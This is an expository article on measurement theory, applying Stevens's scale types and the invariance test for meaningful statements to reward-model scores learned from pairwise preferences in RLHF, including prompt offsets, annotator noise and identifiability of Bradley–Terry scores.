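# Scale types and meaningful statements about learned reward scores

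## Reward scores and scales of measurement

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, the reward score r(x, y), which should reflect how good people find the response. Developers of language models need reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, but almost anyone can choose between two answers. A reward model is trained on many such choices and can then score any answer, including answers that no person has read.

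Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

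Reward scores look like measurements, but they could be measurements of several kinds. A response scored 2.0 might relate to one scored 1.0 as a two-kilogram bag relates to a one-kilogram bag, as 2 °C relates to 1 °C, or only as a harder mineral relates to a softer one. Which relation holds determines, for example, whether an average, a ratio or a cutoff is meaningful. Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago with loudness and intelligence, and the vocabulary of scale types they developed also applies to reward scores, with one addition.

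### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one, so no training pair contains responses to different prompts. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

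P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))))

The link is the function that converts a difference in scores into a probability of choice, and here it is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1.0 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a lead of 2.0 gives 88%, and a lead of 3.0 gives 95%. Only the difference enters the formula, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

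The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1.0 lower. Training changes the network to lower the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The size of the push equals the probability that the model gives to the rejected response, which is 0.73 when the chosen response scores 1.0 lower and 0.05 when it scores 3.0 higher.

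Suppose a hundred annotators see the same pair and 73 of them choose y1. The loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or about 1.0, so the gap reflects how often people chose one response over the other. If all hundred choose y1, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the gap's final width depends on something other than the choices, such as when training stops. Real data rarely has close to a hundred annotators per pair. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, says that the Bradley-Terry model was developed for matching players in games, and that in language-model data annotators make only sparse comparisons among a limited number of responses.

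This method is still the standard one. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for pairwise data and lists as an advantage that it doesn't require absolute ratings, which the paper considers unreliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the method: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores, and choices are independent across pairs and don't depend on the annotator. It adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

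Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from individual solutions labelled correct or incorrect rather than from pairs. They output the probability that a solution is correct. Unlike a score learned from pairs, this probability can be interpreted without looking at a second response.

### Uses of the scores

The simplest use of reward scores is best-of-N selection, which generates several responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is a typical case, and it also used reward scores to measure progress. Its experiment drew eight responses from a small language model for each of 1,000 prompts and used newly trained reward models to select one of the eight. Two other reward models then scored the selected responses. The paper reported the improvement over a baseline reward model relative to that baseline's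 improvement over random selection.

RLHF uses the scores to train a language model, called the policy. The policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers also use scores to filter training data. *OpenReward* (2025) presents a reward model that can use tools. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with several candidate responses to each prompt, the model reached a selection accuracy of 75.18%, against 68.87% for its rival RM-R1, and its selections were then used as good and bad examples to train a policy. Developers can also pool responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones regardless of prompt. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selection across prompts, notes that pooled selection changes which groups of prompts the selected data represents. For large-scale filtering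 and reinforcement learning, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) often favours models that score each response separately, because their scores "can be reused and normalized".

Best-of-eight sampling requires only the order of the eight responses to one prompt. Filtering a mixed pool also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, so that a 4.0 on one prompt can be compared with a 2.0 on another.

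### Stevens's four scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physical scientists, mathematicians and psychologists to decide whether it is possible to measure human sensation. Its test case was the sone scale, which assigns numbers to how loud a tone seems to a listener. The committee argued for seven years without reaching agreement. One member held that any law connecting sensation with stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it means to add two sensations.

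S. S. Stevens, a psychologist who had helped devise the sone scale, wrote the reply, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He defined measurement broadly, as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", and argued that different rules give different kinds of scale. He proposed identifying the kind of scale by asking how its numbers can be changed and still do everything they did before. Later writers call such changes admissible transformations. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, which can be measured equally legitimately in inches or centimetres. Multiplying by 2.54 converts inches to centimetres.

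Stevens distinguished four types of scale. On a *nominal* scale the numbers are labels, like those on football players' shirts. Any one-to-one substitution is admissible, because new numbers identify the players just as well as long as no two players share one. Wright (1997), in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, quotes a later remark in which Stevens asked whether the average of such numbers concerns the players or only the numerals.

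An *ordinal* scale records rank. Mineral hardness is the standard example, because the harder of two minerals scratches the softer. Every increasing function is admissible, so hardnesses of 1, 2 and 3 could equally be 1, 50 and 51. Stevens thought that most scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, means and standard deviations should not be used with them. But he did not want to ban computing them, because doing so often led to useful results.

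Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures and calendar dates are on *interval* scales. The admissible transformations have the form a·x + b, with a positive. Equal differences stay equal, but the zero and the size of the unit are conventions, and Stevens called it meaningless to say that one value on such a scale is twice another.

On a *ratio* scale, the zero is not arbitrary, and the only admissible transformation is multiplication by a positive constant. Length, weight and age are measured on ratio scales. Luce and Suppes explain in *Representational Measurement Theory* that we can choose to count a person's age in years or months, but we have to count from birth.

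Each scale type allows fewer transformations than the one before it, so its numbers carry more information. Stevens concluded that the scale type determines which statistics are legitimate, and statisticians have disputed this rule ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that the rule's revival in the design of statistical software ignores the classical criticisms and several decades of work on data analysis. Even if they are right about which calculations to allow, one can still ask what the result of a calculation refers to.

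### The difference scale

Bradley–Terry scores fit none of the four types exactly. Adding 10 to the scores of all responses to a single prompt leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged, but doubling the scores changes them. A gap of 1.0, which meant a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response would be chosen, becomes a gap of 2.0, which means 88%, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. The scores therefore have an arbitrary zero point and a fixed unit. Stevens's article excludes this combination because he takes it as known that the values of every scale can be multiplied by a constant.

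Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, supply the missing type, the difference scale, a name they believe the philosopher Donald Davidson suggested. The only admissible transformation of a difference scale is adding a constant, so differences are fixed and the zero is arbitrary. Floor numbers work this way. The floor at street level is usually 0 in London and 1 in New York, and the numbers of the floors above it shift by one accordingly. Both conventions count each storey as one, so the difference between two floor numbers is the same under either.

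Suppes and Zinnes also state the result for paired comparisons. If the frequencies with which people choose one item over another obey the Bradley–Terry formula, then scores in the form given above are on a difference scale. The same frequencies can also be represented by replacing each score r with a strength v = exp(r), so that the probability that the first item wins is v1/(v1 + v2). Strengths are on a ratio scale, because multiplying all of them by the same constant changes no probability. Suppes and Zinnes regard the choice between the two forms as a matter of computational convenience. They also argue more generally that scale type depends on the numbers together with the rule that ties them to observations. A reward model's output alone therefore doesn't determine the scale type of its scores.

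According to Wright, Stevens held in 1959 that paired comparisons produce only ordinal scales. The result of Suppes and Zinnes differs because it relies on the logistic link, which gives the scores a unit. Without that assumption, only the order of the scores remains. The order is enough for some purposes. Sun argues that a reward model used for optimisation need only rank responses correctly, and that the Bradley–Terry model is one way among others to achieve that. In reward models, the free constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare responses only within a prompt. Such a constant is called a prompt offset.

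### Six scores and two policies

In an invented example, a reward model has scored three responses to each of two prompts, P and Q.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt P | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Prompt Q | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first response to P beats the second in 73% of comparisons and the third in 95%. The responses to Q are closer in score, so the first beats the second in 62% of comparisons and the third in 73%. No annotator has compared a response to P with a response to Q.

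There are also two policies, each of which gives one response to each prompt. Policy A gives P's first response and Q's third, with scores of 2.0 and 4.0. Policy B gives the second response both times, with scores of 1.0 and 4.5. Someone with this table on the screen might well ask:

1. Is Q's worst response, at 4.0, better than P's best, at 2.0?
2. Is P's first response, at 2.0, twice as good as P's second, at 1.0?
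3. Policy A has a mean score of 3.0 and policy B a mean of 2.75. Is A better than B on average?
4. A cutoff at 3 would keep all three responses to Q and discard all three responses to P. Would it keep the good responses?

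## When a statement about measurements is meaningful

All four questions have arithmetical answers, since 4.0 is more than 2.0, 2.0 is twice 1.0, and 3.0 is more than 2.75. But other sets of scores would fit the annotators' choices just as well, and some of those sets give different answers. Measurement theory has a test for which claims depend on the arbitrary choice of set.

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if "its truth (or falsity) is constant under admissible scale transformations". Fred Roberts gave almost the same definition in 1994. He described claims that fail this test as "just artifacts of the particular version of the scale" in use (quoted in Fisher 2004, *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*). If a claim involves several scales, its truth or falsity must stay the same under admissible transformations of each scale. For example, a claim that relates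 people's weights to their heights must be as true or false in pounds and metres as it is in kilograms and metres.

### Where the admissible transformations come from

Stevens never stated this definition. Roberts credits it to Suppes (1959) and to Suppes and Zinnes, and considers it implicit in Stevens's treatment of admissible transformations. Stevens also had no strict way to establish which transformations are admissible. He counted a scale as interval once there was a procedure for deciding whether two differences are equal. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, shows how weak this requirement is. Asking people whether *Saw IV* and *Maid in Manhattan* are further apart in quality than *Maid in Manhattan* and *The Godfather* would be enough to give film quality an interval scale, even if nobody can compare such gaps.

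Representational measurement theory requires two theorems instead. It starts from objects and the observable relations among them. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, uses the example of rigid rods, where one rod extends further than another when the two are side by side. A representation theorem states the conditions under which numbers can match such observations, with the longer rod always getting the larger number. One condition is that if rod A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. The film ratings would also have to meet conditions. If people judge one gap larger than a second, the second larger than a third, and the third larger than the first, no numbers can match their judgments.

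A uniqueness theorem then establishes how all the matching sets of numbers are related, which determines the scale type. If we can only compare rods side by side, any increasing function turns one matching set into another, and the scale is ordinal. If we also lay rods end to end and require the number for the combined length to be the sum of the two separate numbers, the only admissible transformations left are multiplications by a positive constant, so length has a ratio scale.

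Luce and Suppes date the modern theory of this kind of measurement to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901. In their view, the physicists who doubted psychological measurement in the 1940s were right that the classical models mostly didn't suit psychology, but wrong to conclude that sound psychological measurement was impossible. Nobody can lay two sensations end to end, but other kinds of observation can also justify assigning numbers.

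Under Suppes and Zinnes's definition, only the class of admissible transformations matters, so not every arithmetical step needs a physical counterpart. They mention an older view, under which meaningful statements may use only mathematical operations that correspond to known physical ones. On that view, it would be pointless to average reward scores until somebody explained what it means to add two responses.

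### Applying the test

To apply the definition, we write the claim as a relation between numbers and name the admissible transformations. We then either prove that all of them preserve the relation or find one that does not.

Take "today is twice as hot as yesterday". As a relation between numbers, it is

t(today) = 2 · t(yesterday)

Ordinary temperature has an interval scale, so each temperature t may be replaced by a·t + b, where a is positive. If it is 20 °C today and was 10 °C yesterday, the claim that today's temperature is twice yesterday's is true in Celsius. It is false in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 68 and 50. One counterexample is enough to show that the claim is meaningless for these scales.

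"The temperature rose twice as much on Wednesday as on Tuesday" does better. With t0, t1 and t2 for the temperatures on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the claim is

t2 − t1 = 2 · (t1 − t0)

When every t is replaced by a·t + b, the constant b cancels within each difference, leaving a·(t2 − t1) = 2a·(t1 − t0). Dividing by a gives back the original equation, so the claim is true on all these scales or false on all of them. For example, readings of 10, 14 and 22 °C are 50, 57.2 and 71.6 °F. The rises are 4 and 8 degrees in Celsius and 7.2 and 14.4 in Fahrenheit, so the second rise is twice the first on both scales.

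Whether a statement is meaningful depends on the whole statement, not on any single operation in it. Suppes and Zinnes show this with two claims that both add temperatures. The first is that the mean maximum temperature was higher in January than in February. This claim is meaningful because changing the scale turns each mean m into a·m + b, which preserves their order. The second is that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third. This claim is not meaningful, because its truth can change with the scale. If the values are 1, 2 and 2, it is true, because 1 + 2 is more than 2. If the zero moves so that every value falls by one, it becomes false, because 0 + 1 is not more than 1.

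A claim with an unspecified constant can be meaningful for some scale types and not for others. Suppose the claim is that two scores add up to the same total for everyone in a group. If both scores are on difference scales, adding 5 to all the first scores and 2 to all the second ones raises everyone's total by 7, so the totals stay equal. The same claim about weight and height is not meaningful, because changing from kilograms to pounds alters heavy people's totals by more than light people's.

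Comparisons of means are usually not meaningful on ordinal scales. Roberts gives an example with two groups of three people, each rated from 1 to 5. The first group's ratings are 4, 4 and 4, and the second's are 5, 4 and 1, so the means are 4 and 3.33. He then replaces the five ratings, from lowest to highest, with 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200. This keeps the order of the ratings but changes the means to 100 and 101, so the second group now has the higher mean.

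Some data sets don't have this problem. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) gives the exact condition, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. The first group has the higher mean under every increasing transformation if and only if the share of its ratings at or below each level of the scale is never larger than the second group's, and is smaller at some level. Roberts's groups don't meet the condition, because the second group has both the highest rating and the lowest.

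### Truth, usefulness and statistical tests

A meaningful statement can be false. "The temperature rose three times as much on Wednesday as on Tuesday" is false of the readings above in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. It passes the test because changing the scale doesn't change whether it is true.

But calling a claim meaningless suggests that nobody can understand it, and people do understand "twice as hot". Larroulet Philippi sides with the psychologist Joel Michell, who prefers to speak of valid inference. In his terms, nobody can validly infer from the thermometer readings that one day was twice as hot as another. This wording better describes what is wrong with a claim that fails the test. It also allows that numbers can be useful even when the claims people make with them fail. An offset between two prompts, for instance, could help a developer select data even though no training comparison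 determines it.

Statistical permissibility is a separate matter. In an example from Williams, four people say how satisfied they are with their lives. Two own pets and answer "very satisfied" and "moderately satisfied". The other two answer "moderately dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied". With the answers coded 4, 3, 2 and 1, a t test of the difference in means gives p = 0.106, which is not statistically significant. With the codes 1002, 1000, 1 and 0, which keep the same order, it gives p < 0.001. The Mann–Whitney test uses only ranks, so it gives p = 0.33 both times.

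Neither t test contains a mistake. Williams points out that such tests make assumptions about the distribution of the data or the errors, but rarely about scale type. A permutation test of two means assumes no particular distribution, yet its result still changes with the coding. The textbook advice to avoid "parametric" tests (those that assume a particular probability distribution) with ordinal data therefore does not solve this problem. As Hand puts it, one can carry out a valid test of a meaningless hypothesis, and its result then concerns one particular assignment of numbers.

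Williams also reports the objection that a researcher may not care whether her finding still holds under a coding as odd as 1002, 1000, 1 and 0. She can ignore such codings, but her finding is then about life satisfaction as coded from 1 to 4, and she needs some reason to think that this spacing matches something about the people she asked.

### What the program outputs and what the response is worth

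A sentence about a reward score can have two readings. In the first, "This model outputs 3.1 for this response" states a fact about a program, which anyone with the same model and text can check by running it. Rescaling doesn't make the sentence false, because adding 10 to the output makes a different program, and the original still outputs 3.1.

"This response is worth 3.1" is a claim about the response, so the test for meaningfulness applies to it. The claim fails the test because a prompt offset of 10 would change the score to 13.1, and nothing the annotators did makes 3.1 right and 13.1 wrong.

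Suppes and Zinnes make a similar distinction about the weather. The claim about the ratio of two temperatures becomes plainly true or false when it specifies the Fahrenheit scale, but it then describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. They add that if the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish the Fahrenheit scale from the centigrade scale, which is absurd.

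People switch from one reading to the other without noticing. Suppose a training log accurately records that one response scored 3.1 and another 1.55. A reader who concludes that the first response is twice as good is making a claim the log doesn't support.

### Football numbers

The best-known attack on Stevens's rules is a 1953 story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. A professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a vending machine, and the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician calculates that all the numbers put into the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The professor protests that one can't do this with football numbers, and the statistician replies that the arithmetic doesn't depend on where the numbers came from. The calculation is still informative, because it gives the mean of 1,600 numbers drawn at random a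 standard error of 16/√1600, or 0.4. A team whose numbers average several points below 54.3 therefore has good reason to suspect the machine.

An early reply, *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, remarks that Lord didn't explicitly state the purpose of his paper. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (2009) treats the story as a challenge to Stevens's rules. The argument is that shirt numbers are only labels, yet averaging them led to a sensible conclusion.

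But the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. The team is complaining about the particular numerals on its shirts, and different ones might have given it no cause to complain. In the terms of the previous section, the statistician is making a claim about what a device put out. If he had concluded from their lower mean that first-year players are worse at football, renumbering the shirts could have reversed his finding.

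In 1965, Ernest Adams, Robert Fagot and Richard Robinson made a more general repair to Stevens's theory. Hand credits them with shifting the question from statistics to the statements people make with them. Lord's statistician may calculate any mean he likes, and whether it is appropriate depends on what he uses it to say. This removes Stevens's lists of permitted statistics, the most heavily criticized part of his theory.

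The three also doubted whether invariance is the fundamental criterion. They conjectured that a claim is meaningful if one can define it in terms of the observations the scale is based on, such as which of two rods extends further. Hand finds the idea appealing but hard to make exact, and keeps to invariance. Definability is the stricter requirement, so some claims that pass the invariance test would fail it. Suppes and Zinnes likewise concede in a footnote that invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. Neither point makes a claim meaningful if it fails the invariance test.

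### Scale types and the practice of data analysis

In passages that Hand quotes, Velleman and Wilkinson object that forbidden statistics have often produced results that were scientifically meaningful and useful for decisions. They say that a scientist must be open to any interesting pattern, and that the scale type of data may depend partly on the questions people ask of it.

Hand agrees that anything is allowed when searching for patterns, but he holds tests of a definite hypothesis to a stricter standard. He expects a pattern that exists under only one arbitrary assignment of numbers to be of little empirical interest.

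The two sides also disagree about speed and duration, which Velleman and Wilkinson consider equally valid interval scales for the same events. Suppose four people each walk 10 km, the first pair at 10 and 2 km/h and the second at 5 and 4 km/h. The first pair have the higher mean speed, 6 km/h against 4.5, but also the longer mean time, 3 hours (from 1 and 5) against 2.25 (from 2 and 2.5). Hand sees no paradox here, since speed and duration are different quantities, and a researcher who cares about one of them should average that one. If both are stand-ins for something else, such as fitness, the data support only an order, and neither comparison of means shows which pair is fitter. Hand also passes on a warning against taking logarithms of calves' weights before averaging them, because farmers are paid by the kilogram.

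Velleman and Wilkinson are right that scale type should not dictate which statistics an analyst uses to explore data. An analyst who finds something using an average that the scale type rules out should still check whether the finding holds under other admissible assignments of numbers before reporting it as a fact about the world.

### Numbers as the product of an instrument

Hand also describes operationalism, a theory of measurement under which the test rules nothing out. It defines a quantity by the procedure that measures it. For example, a procedure might number ten reference rocks from 1 to 10 in order of hardness, then give any new rock the number of the softest reference rock that is harder than it. A representationalist would call the mean hardness of a pile of rocks meaningless, because the reference rocks could equally have had other numbers in the same order. An operationalist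 would accept the mean, because the procedure yields only these numbers, and anyone with the same ten rocks can repeat the measurement and use it to predict the averages of other piles.

Hand contrasts both theories with a classical one, in which quantities exist before anyone measures them. He compares the three using a scale that measures preference between two alternatives. The representationalist holds that the rating gives only an order. The classical theorist may hold that the rating is a poor measure of a real quantity of preference. The operationalist defines preference as the number the scale produces.

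If a developer took the operational view of a reward model, every average and cutoff would be legitimate. But a second reward model trained on the same choices would define a second quantity, so if the two scored a response differently, neither would be wrong. Nobody could yet infer from a high score how good people find the response, either. The measurement theorist Reinhard Niederée, whom Hand quotes, says that in many scientific contexts the operational strategy "usually just begs the question". Hand defends the strategy where the numbers predict other things well. That defence is reasonable, but somebody has to collect evidence of successful prediction for each reward model.

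### Between ordinal and interval

Larroulet Philippi argues that the usual list of scale types is too short. Textbook writers assume that a scale which ranks correctly but isn't an interval scale must be ordinal, and so they forbid averages. But a researcher may know something about the sizes of the steps without knowing that they are equal. The ban is justified only if she is certain that the steps are wildly unequal or knows nothing about them, and Larroulet Philippi thinks both cases are rare. Even the standard example of an ordinal scale, the Mohs hardness scale for minerals, is doubtful. Friedrich Mohs believed that its steps, apart from the last, were not very different in size, and later measurements largely confirmed this.

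Partial knowledge of the step sizes can be enough to compare means. Larroulet Philippi imagines a researcher who knows that no step is three or more times as large as any other. She compares Roberts's two groups, one with ratings of 4, 4 and 4 and the other with 5, 4 and 1. The first group has the higher mean whenever the step from 4 to 5 is smaller than the three steps from 1 to 4 combined. Her knowledge guarantees this, so she can conclude that the first group has the higher mean without knowing the size of any step. She would reject Roberts's second set of numbers, because its steps are 17, 30, 50 and 100, and the largest is almost six times the smallest.

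Larroulet Philippi doesn't present this as a refutation of representational theory, and the test can accommodate it because the definition works with any class of transformations, including unnamed ones. The researcher only has to say why she excludes other transformations. Here her reason comes from what she knows about the steps, since the ratings establish only an order.

The claim that one day is "twice as hot" as another fails the test for meaningfulness when it is based on Celsius or Fahrenheit readings. Physicists eventually gave it a definite truth value because the theory of heat supplied a zero that is not a convention. On the kelvin scale, 20 °C is about 293 and 10 °C is about 283, so the warmer day is about 3.5% hotter. More readings from an ordinary thermometer would not have shown this. Similarly, a claim about reward scores that fails the test may still be true in some sense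 that people care about, but establishing it requires evidence other than more choices of the kind that trained the reward model.

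## Which transformations comparison data leaves open

To test whether a statement about scores is meaningful, we need to know the class of admissible transformations. For reward scores, that class depends on what we assume about how annotators choose. The table lists four assumptions, from strongest to weakest, each of which gives a different class. The last two columns show altered versions of the scores from the earlier example (2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 for prompt P; 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0 for prompt Q). If a row's assumption holds, its altered scores fit the choices exactly as well as the originals.

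| Class | Admissible change | Assumption | P, altered | Q, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | r + c(x) | The Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly | 12.0, 11.0, 9.0 | 5.0, 4.5, 4.0 |
| COMMON UNIT | a·r + c(x) | The formula holds with one unknown noise level | 4.0, 2.0, −2.0 | 10.0, 9.0, 8.0 |
| SEPARATE UNITS | a(x)·r + c(x) | The noise level may differ between prompts | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 20.0, 18.0, 16.0 |
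| ORDER ONLY | a separate increasing function for each prompt | Only the direction of preference is reliable | 2.0, 1.9, −50.0 | 5.0, 0.0, −0.1 |

### Known probabilities and a fixed link

Start with ideal data. For every pair of responses to a prompt, we know the probability p that an annotator prefers the first. No p is 0 or 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula holds. Solving it for the difference in scores gives

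r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. For prompt P, the first response beats the second in 73% of comparisons, the second beats the third in 88%, and the first beats the third in 95%. The log-odds are 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The first two add up to the third, as they must if scores exist.

Now let a second set of scores, r′, give the same probabilities. Its differences equal the same log-odds, so

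r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

and therefore

r′(x, y1) − r(x, y1) = r′(x, y2) − r(x, y2)

Going from r to r′ changes both scores by the same amount. Repeating the step for the prompt's other responses gives r′ = r + c(x), which is SHIFT. Nothing in the argument relates c(P) to c(Q).

Another fixed link would give the same class but different gaps. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the appeal of an item varies from moment to moment along a normal curve, and that people choose whichever item appeals more at the time. This makes the link the cumulative normal distribution, and Suppes and Zinnes show that the scores are again on a difference scale if the spread of the curve is fixed. Under this link, P's three percentages would require gaps of 0.62, 1.18 and 1.67. But the two smaller gaps must add up to the largest, and they add up to 1.80, so no scores fit.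 Exact probabilities for three responses can therefore rule out a link.

Pairwise comparisons can't fully determine how people's judgments vary from moment to moment. The logistic link follows from Thurstone's account if this variation has a double exponential distribution instead of a normal one. Yellott proved in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that other distributions lead to the same pair-comparison model. The double exponential is the sole possibility only when people choose among three items at a time.

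A developer can also construct the comparison data so that the logistic formula is true. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the formula holds if, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the first source's probability of producing it to the second's. Producing the chosen response by editing the rejected one breaks this independence, and they regard strong violations of independence as a sign that the formula may not suit the data.

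### Noise of unknown size

Tired or hurried annotators choose less consistently than careful ones. A factor β, which is larger for more careful annotators, adds this to the formula:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))))

The choices now determine only the product of β and the gap between scores. If scores r fit with noise factor β, then scores a·r fit equally well with β/a. When one unknown β applies to all prompts, the same a multiplies every score, and the class is COMMON UNIT. Suppes and Zinnes reach the same result for Thurstone's model, where leaving the spread unknown changes the difference scale to an interval scale.

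Setting β to 1 is a legitimate convention that makes annotator noise the unit of the scores. Suppes and Zinnes want strong psychological arguments before anyone adds a parameter that the mathematics doesn't need. Xing (2026) gives such an argument for reward scores in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, interpreting β as the attention an annotator gives to a comparison. A near-even split can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw which few annotators notice. With β fixed at 1, both cases count as a small gap. When the gap is small, the minimum number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better grows roughly as 1/β², so halving attention roughly quadruples the number needed.

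If annotators find some prompts harder to judge than others, β depends on the prompt and each prompt has its own factor a(x), which gives SEPARATE UNITS. If Q asks for a tax calculation, its gaps of 0.5 could reflect answers that differ slightly in quality, or answers that differ a lot but that annotators could barely tell apart.

There is some evidence that β varies a lot. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two rotated bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenter set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The slope that converts a gap into log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, a factor of six. The experiment measured variation between people judging bars rather than between prompts, but different annotators usually judge different prompts, so differences between annotators become differences between prompts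 in the pooled data.

### Only the direction of preference

The noise may also differ between pairs of responses to the same prompt, since one pair might differ obviously and another subtly. Xing proves that if β can take any positive value for each pair, any scores fit as long as the preferred response in every compared pair scores higher. The required β is the log-odds divided by the score gap. The altered scores of 2.0, 1.9 and −50.0 for P therefore fit. The first pair has log-odds of 1.0 and a gap of 0.1, so β is 10. The second has log-odds of 2.0 and a gap of 51.9, so β is about 0.04.

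This leaves ORDER ONLY. The same class applies if an analyst trusts which response most people prefer but not the size of the majority. Even the order may then be incomplete. If the first and third responses each beat the second, and nobody compared the first with the third, the order of those two is open. Under SHIFT, the same comparisons settle their order. If the first response leads the second by 1.0 and the third leads the second by 2.0, the third leads the first by 1.0.

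Even the order depends on the assumption that annotators have no other leanings. They may favour the response shown first, or a familiar format. Xing shows that if each pair can have its own arbitrary leaning, any scores fit the choices. A consistent leaning is harder to notice because the Bradley–Terry formula can still fit perfectly. If annotators consistently favour concise answers, for example, the scores include a bonus for concision.

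### An unknown link shared by all pairs

A developer who doubts the logistic link may still be able to learn more than the order of the scores. Suppose some unknown increasing function converts score gaps into choice probabilities, and the function is the same for every pair. Then one pair has a larger gap than another exactly when its choice probability is higher. Suppes and Zinnes call such data a monotone system.

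With three responses this requirement is weak. Prompt P's percentages require only that the gap between the first and second responses be smaller than the gap between the second and third, so scores of 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0 would fit. Suppes and Zinnes derive a much stronger result, that the scores are unique up to a linear transformation, for what they call an infinite difference system. The axioms of such a system assume an unlimited supply of finely graded items.

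The reason is that gaps add up. If the first response leads the second by s and the second leads the third by t, the first leads the third by s + t. Suppose a different link replaces each gap g with h(g). The new gaps must also add up, so h(s + t) = h(s) + h(t). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation for all gaps are multiplications by a positive constant. If one link governs all prompts and the data cover enough gaps of different sizes, the result is COMMON UNIT. Finite data narrow the possibilities, but not all the way to COMMON UNIT.

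Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy trained on them. His methods train a policy directly while leaving the link unrestricted.

### One offset for each prompt

Each prompt has its own offset because annotators compare responses only within a prompt. Each response can be drawn as a point, with a line between two points if annotators have compared those responses. Each line fixes the difference between two scores. Adding the differences along a path gives the difference between the scores at its ends, so one score in a connected group determines all the others. Xing proves that if scores fit the log-odds on a connected graph, they are unique up to one additive constant. No line connects responses to different prompts, and separate groups have separate constants.

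A dataset with 50,000 prompts and two responses to each has 100,000 scores, but the annotators' choices fix only the 50,000 gaps between paired scores. This leaves 50,000 free constants, one for each prompt. A prompt can have more than one free constant if comparisons don't link all its responses. For example, if annotators compare only its first response with its second and its third with its fourth, the scores of the two pairs can shift independently.

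Public leaderboards apply the same formula to a different graph. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the items there are the language models themselves, and that each vote compares two models' responses to one prompt. Votes on thousands of prompts add lines to the same graph. If that graph is connected, one constant is free for the whole leaderboard.

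Statisticians usually remove a free constant by convention. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, describe two common choices, setting one item's score to zero or making all scores sum to zero. They recommend the second because it minimises the total variance of the estimates, whereas a badly chosen reference item adds its uncertainty to the other estimates. Both choices give the same predicted probabilities. Reward scores would need a convention for every prompt, unless the data included comparisons between responses to different prompts.

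Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study a more general setting, in which an agent earns a reward for each step between states and a labeller compares whole trajectories. They assume unlimited data and a labeller whose choices follow the logistic formula, applied to total rewards. Two kinds of change to the rewards still cannot be detected. The first is any change to the rewards for steps that can never occur. The second, called potential shaping, assigns a number to each state and adjusts the reward for each step by the change in that number. These adjustments cancel along a trajectory, so only the starting state's number affects the total.

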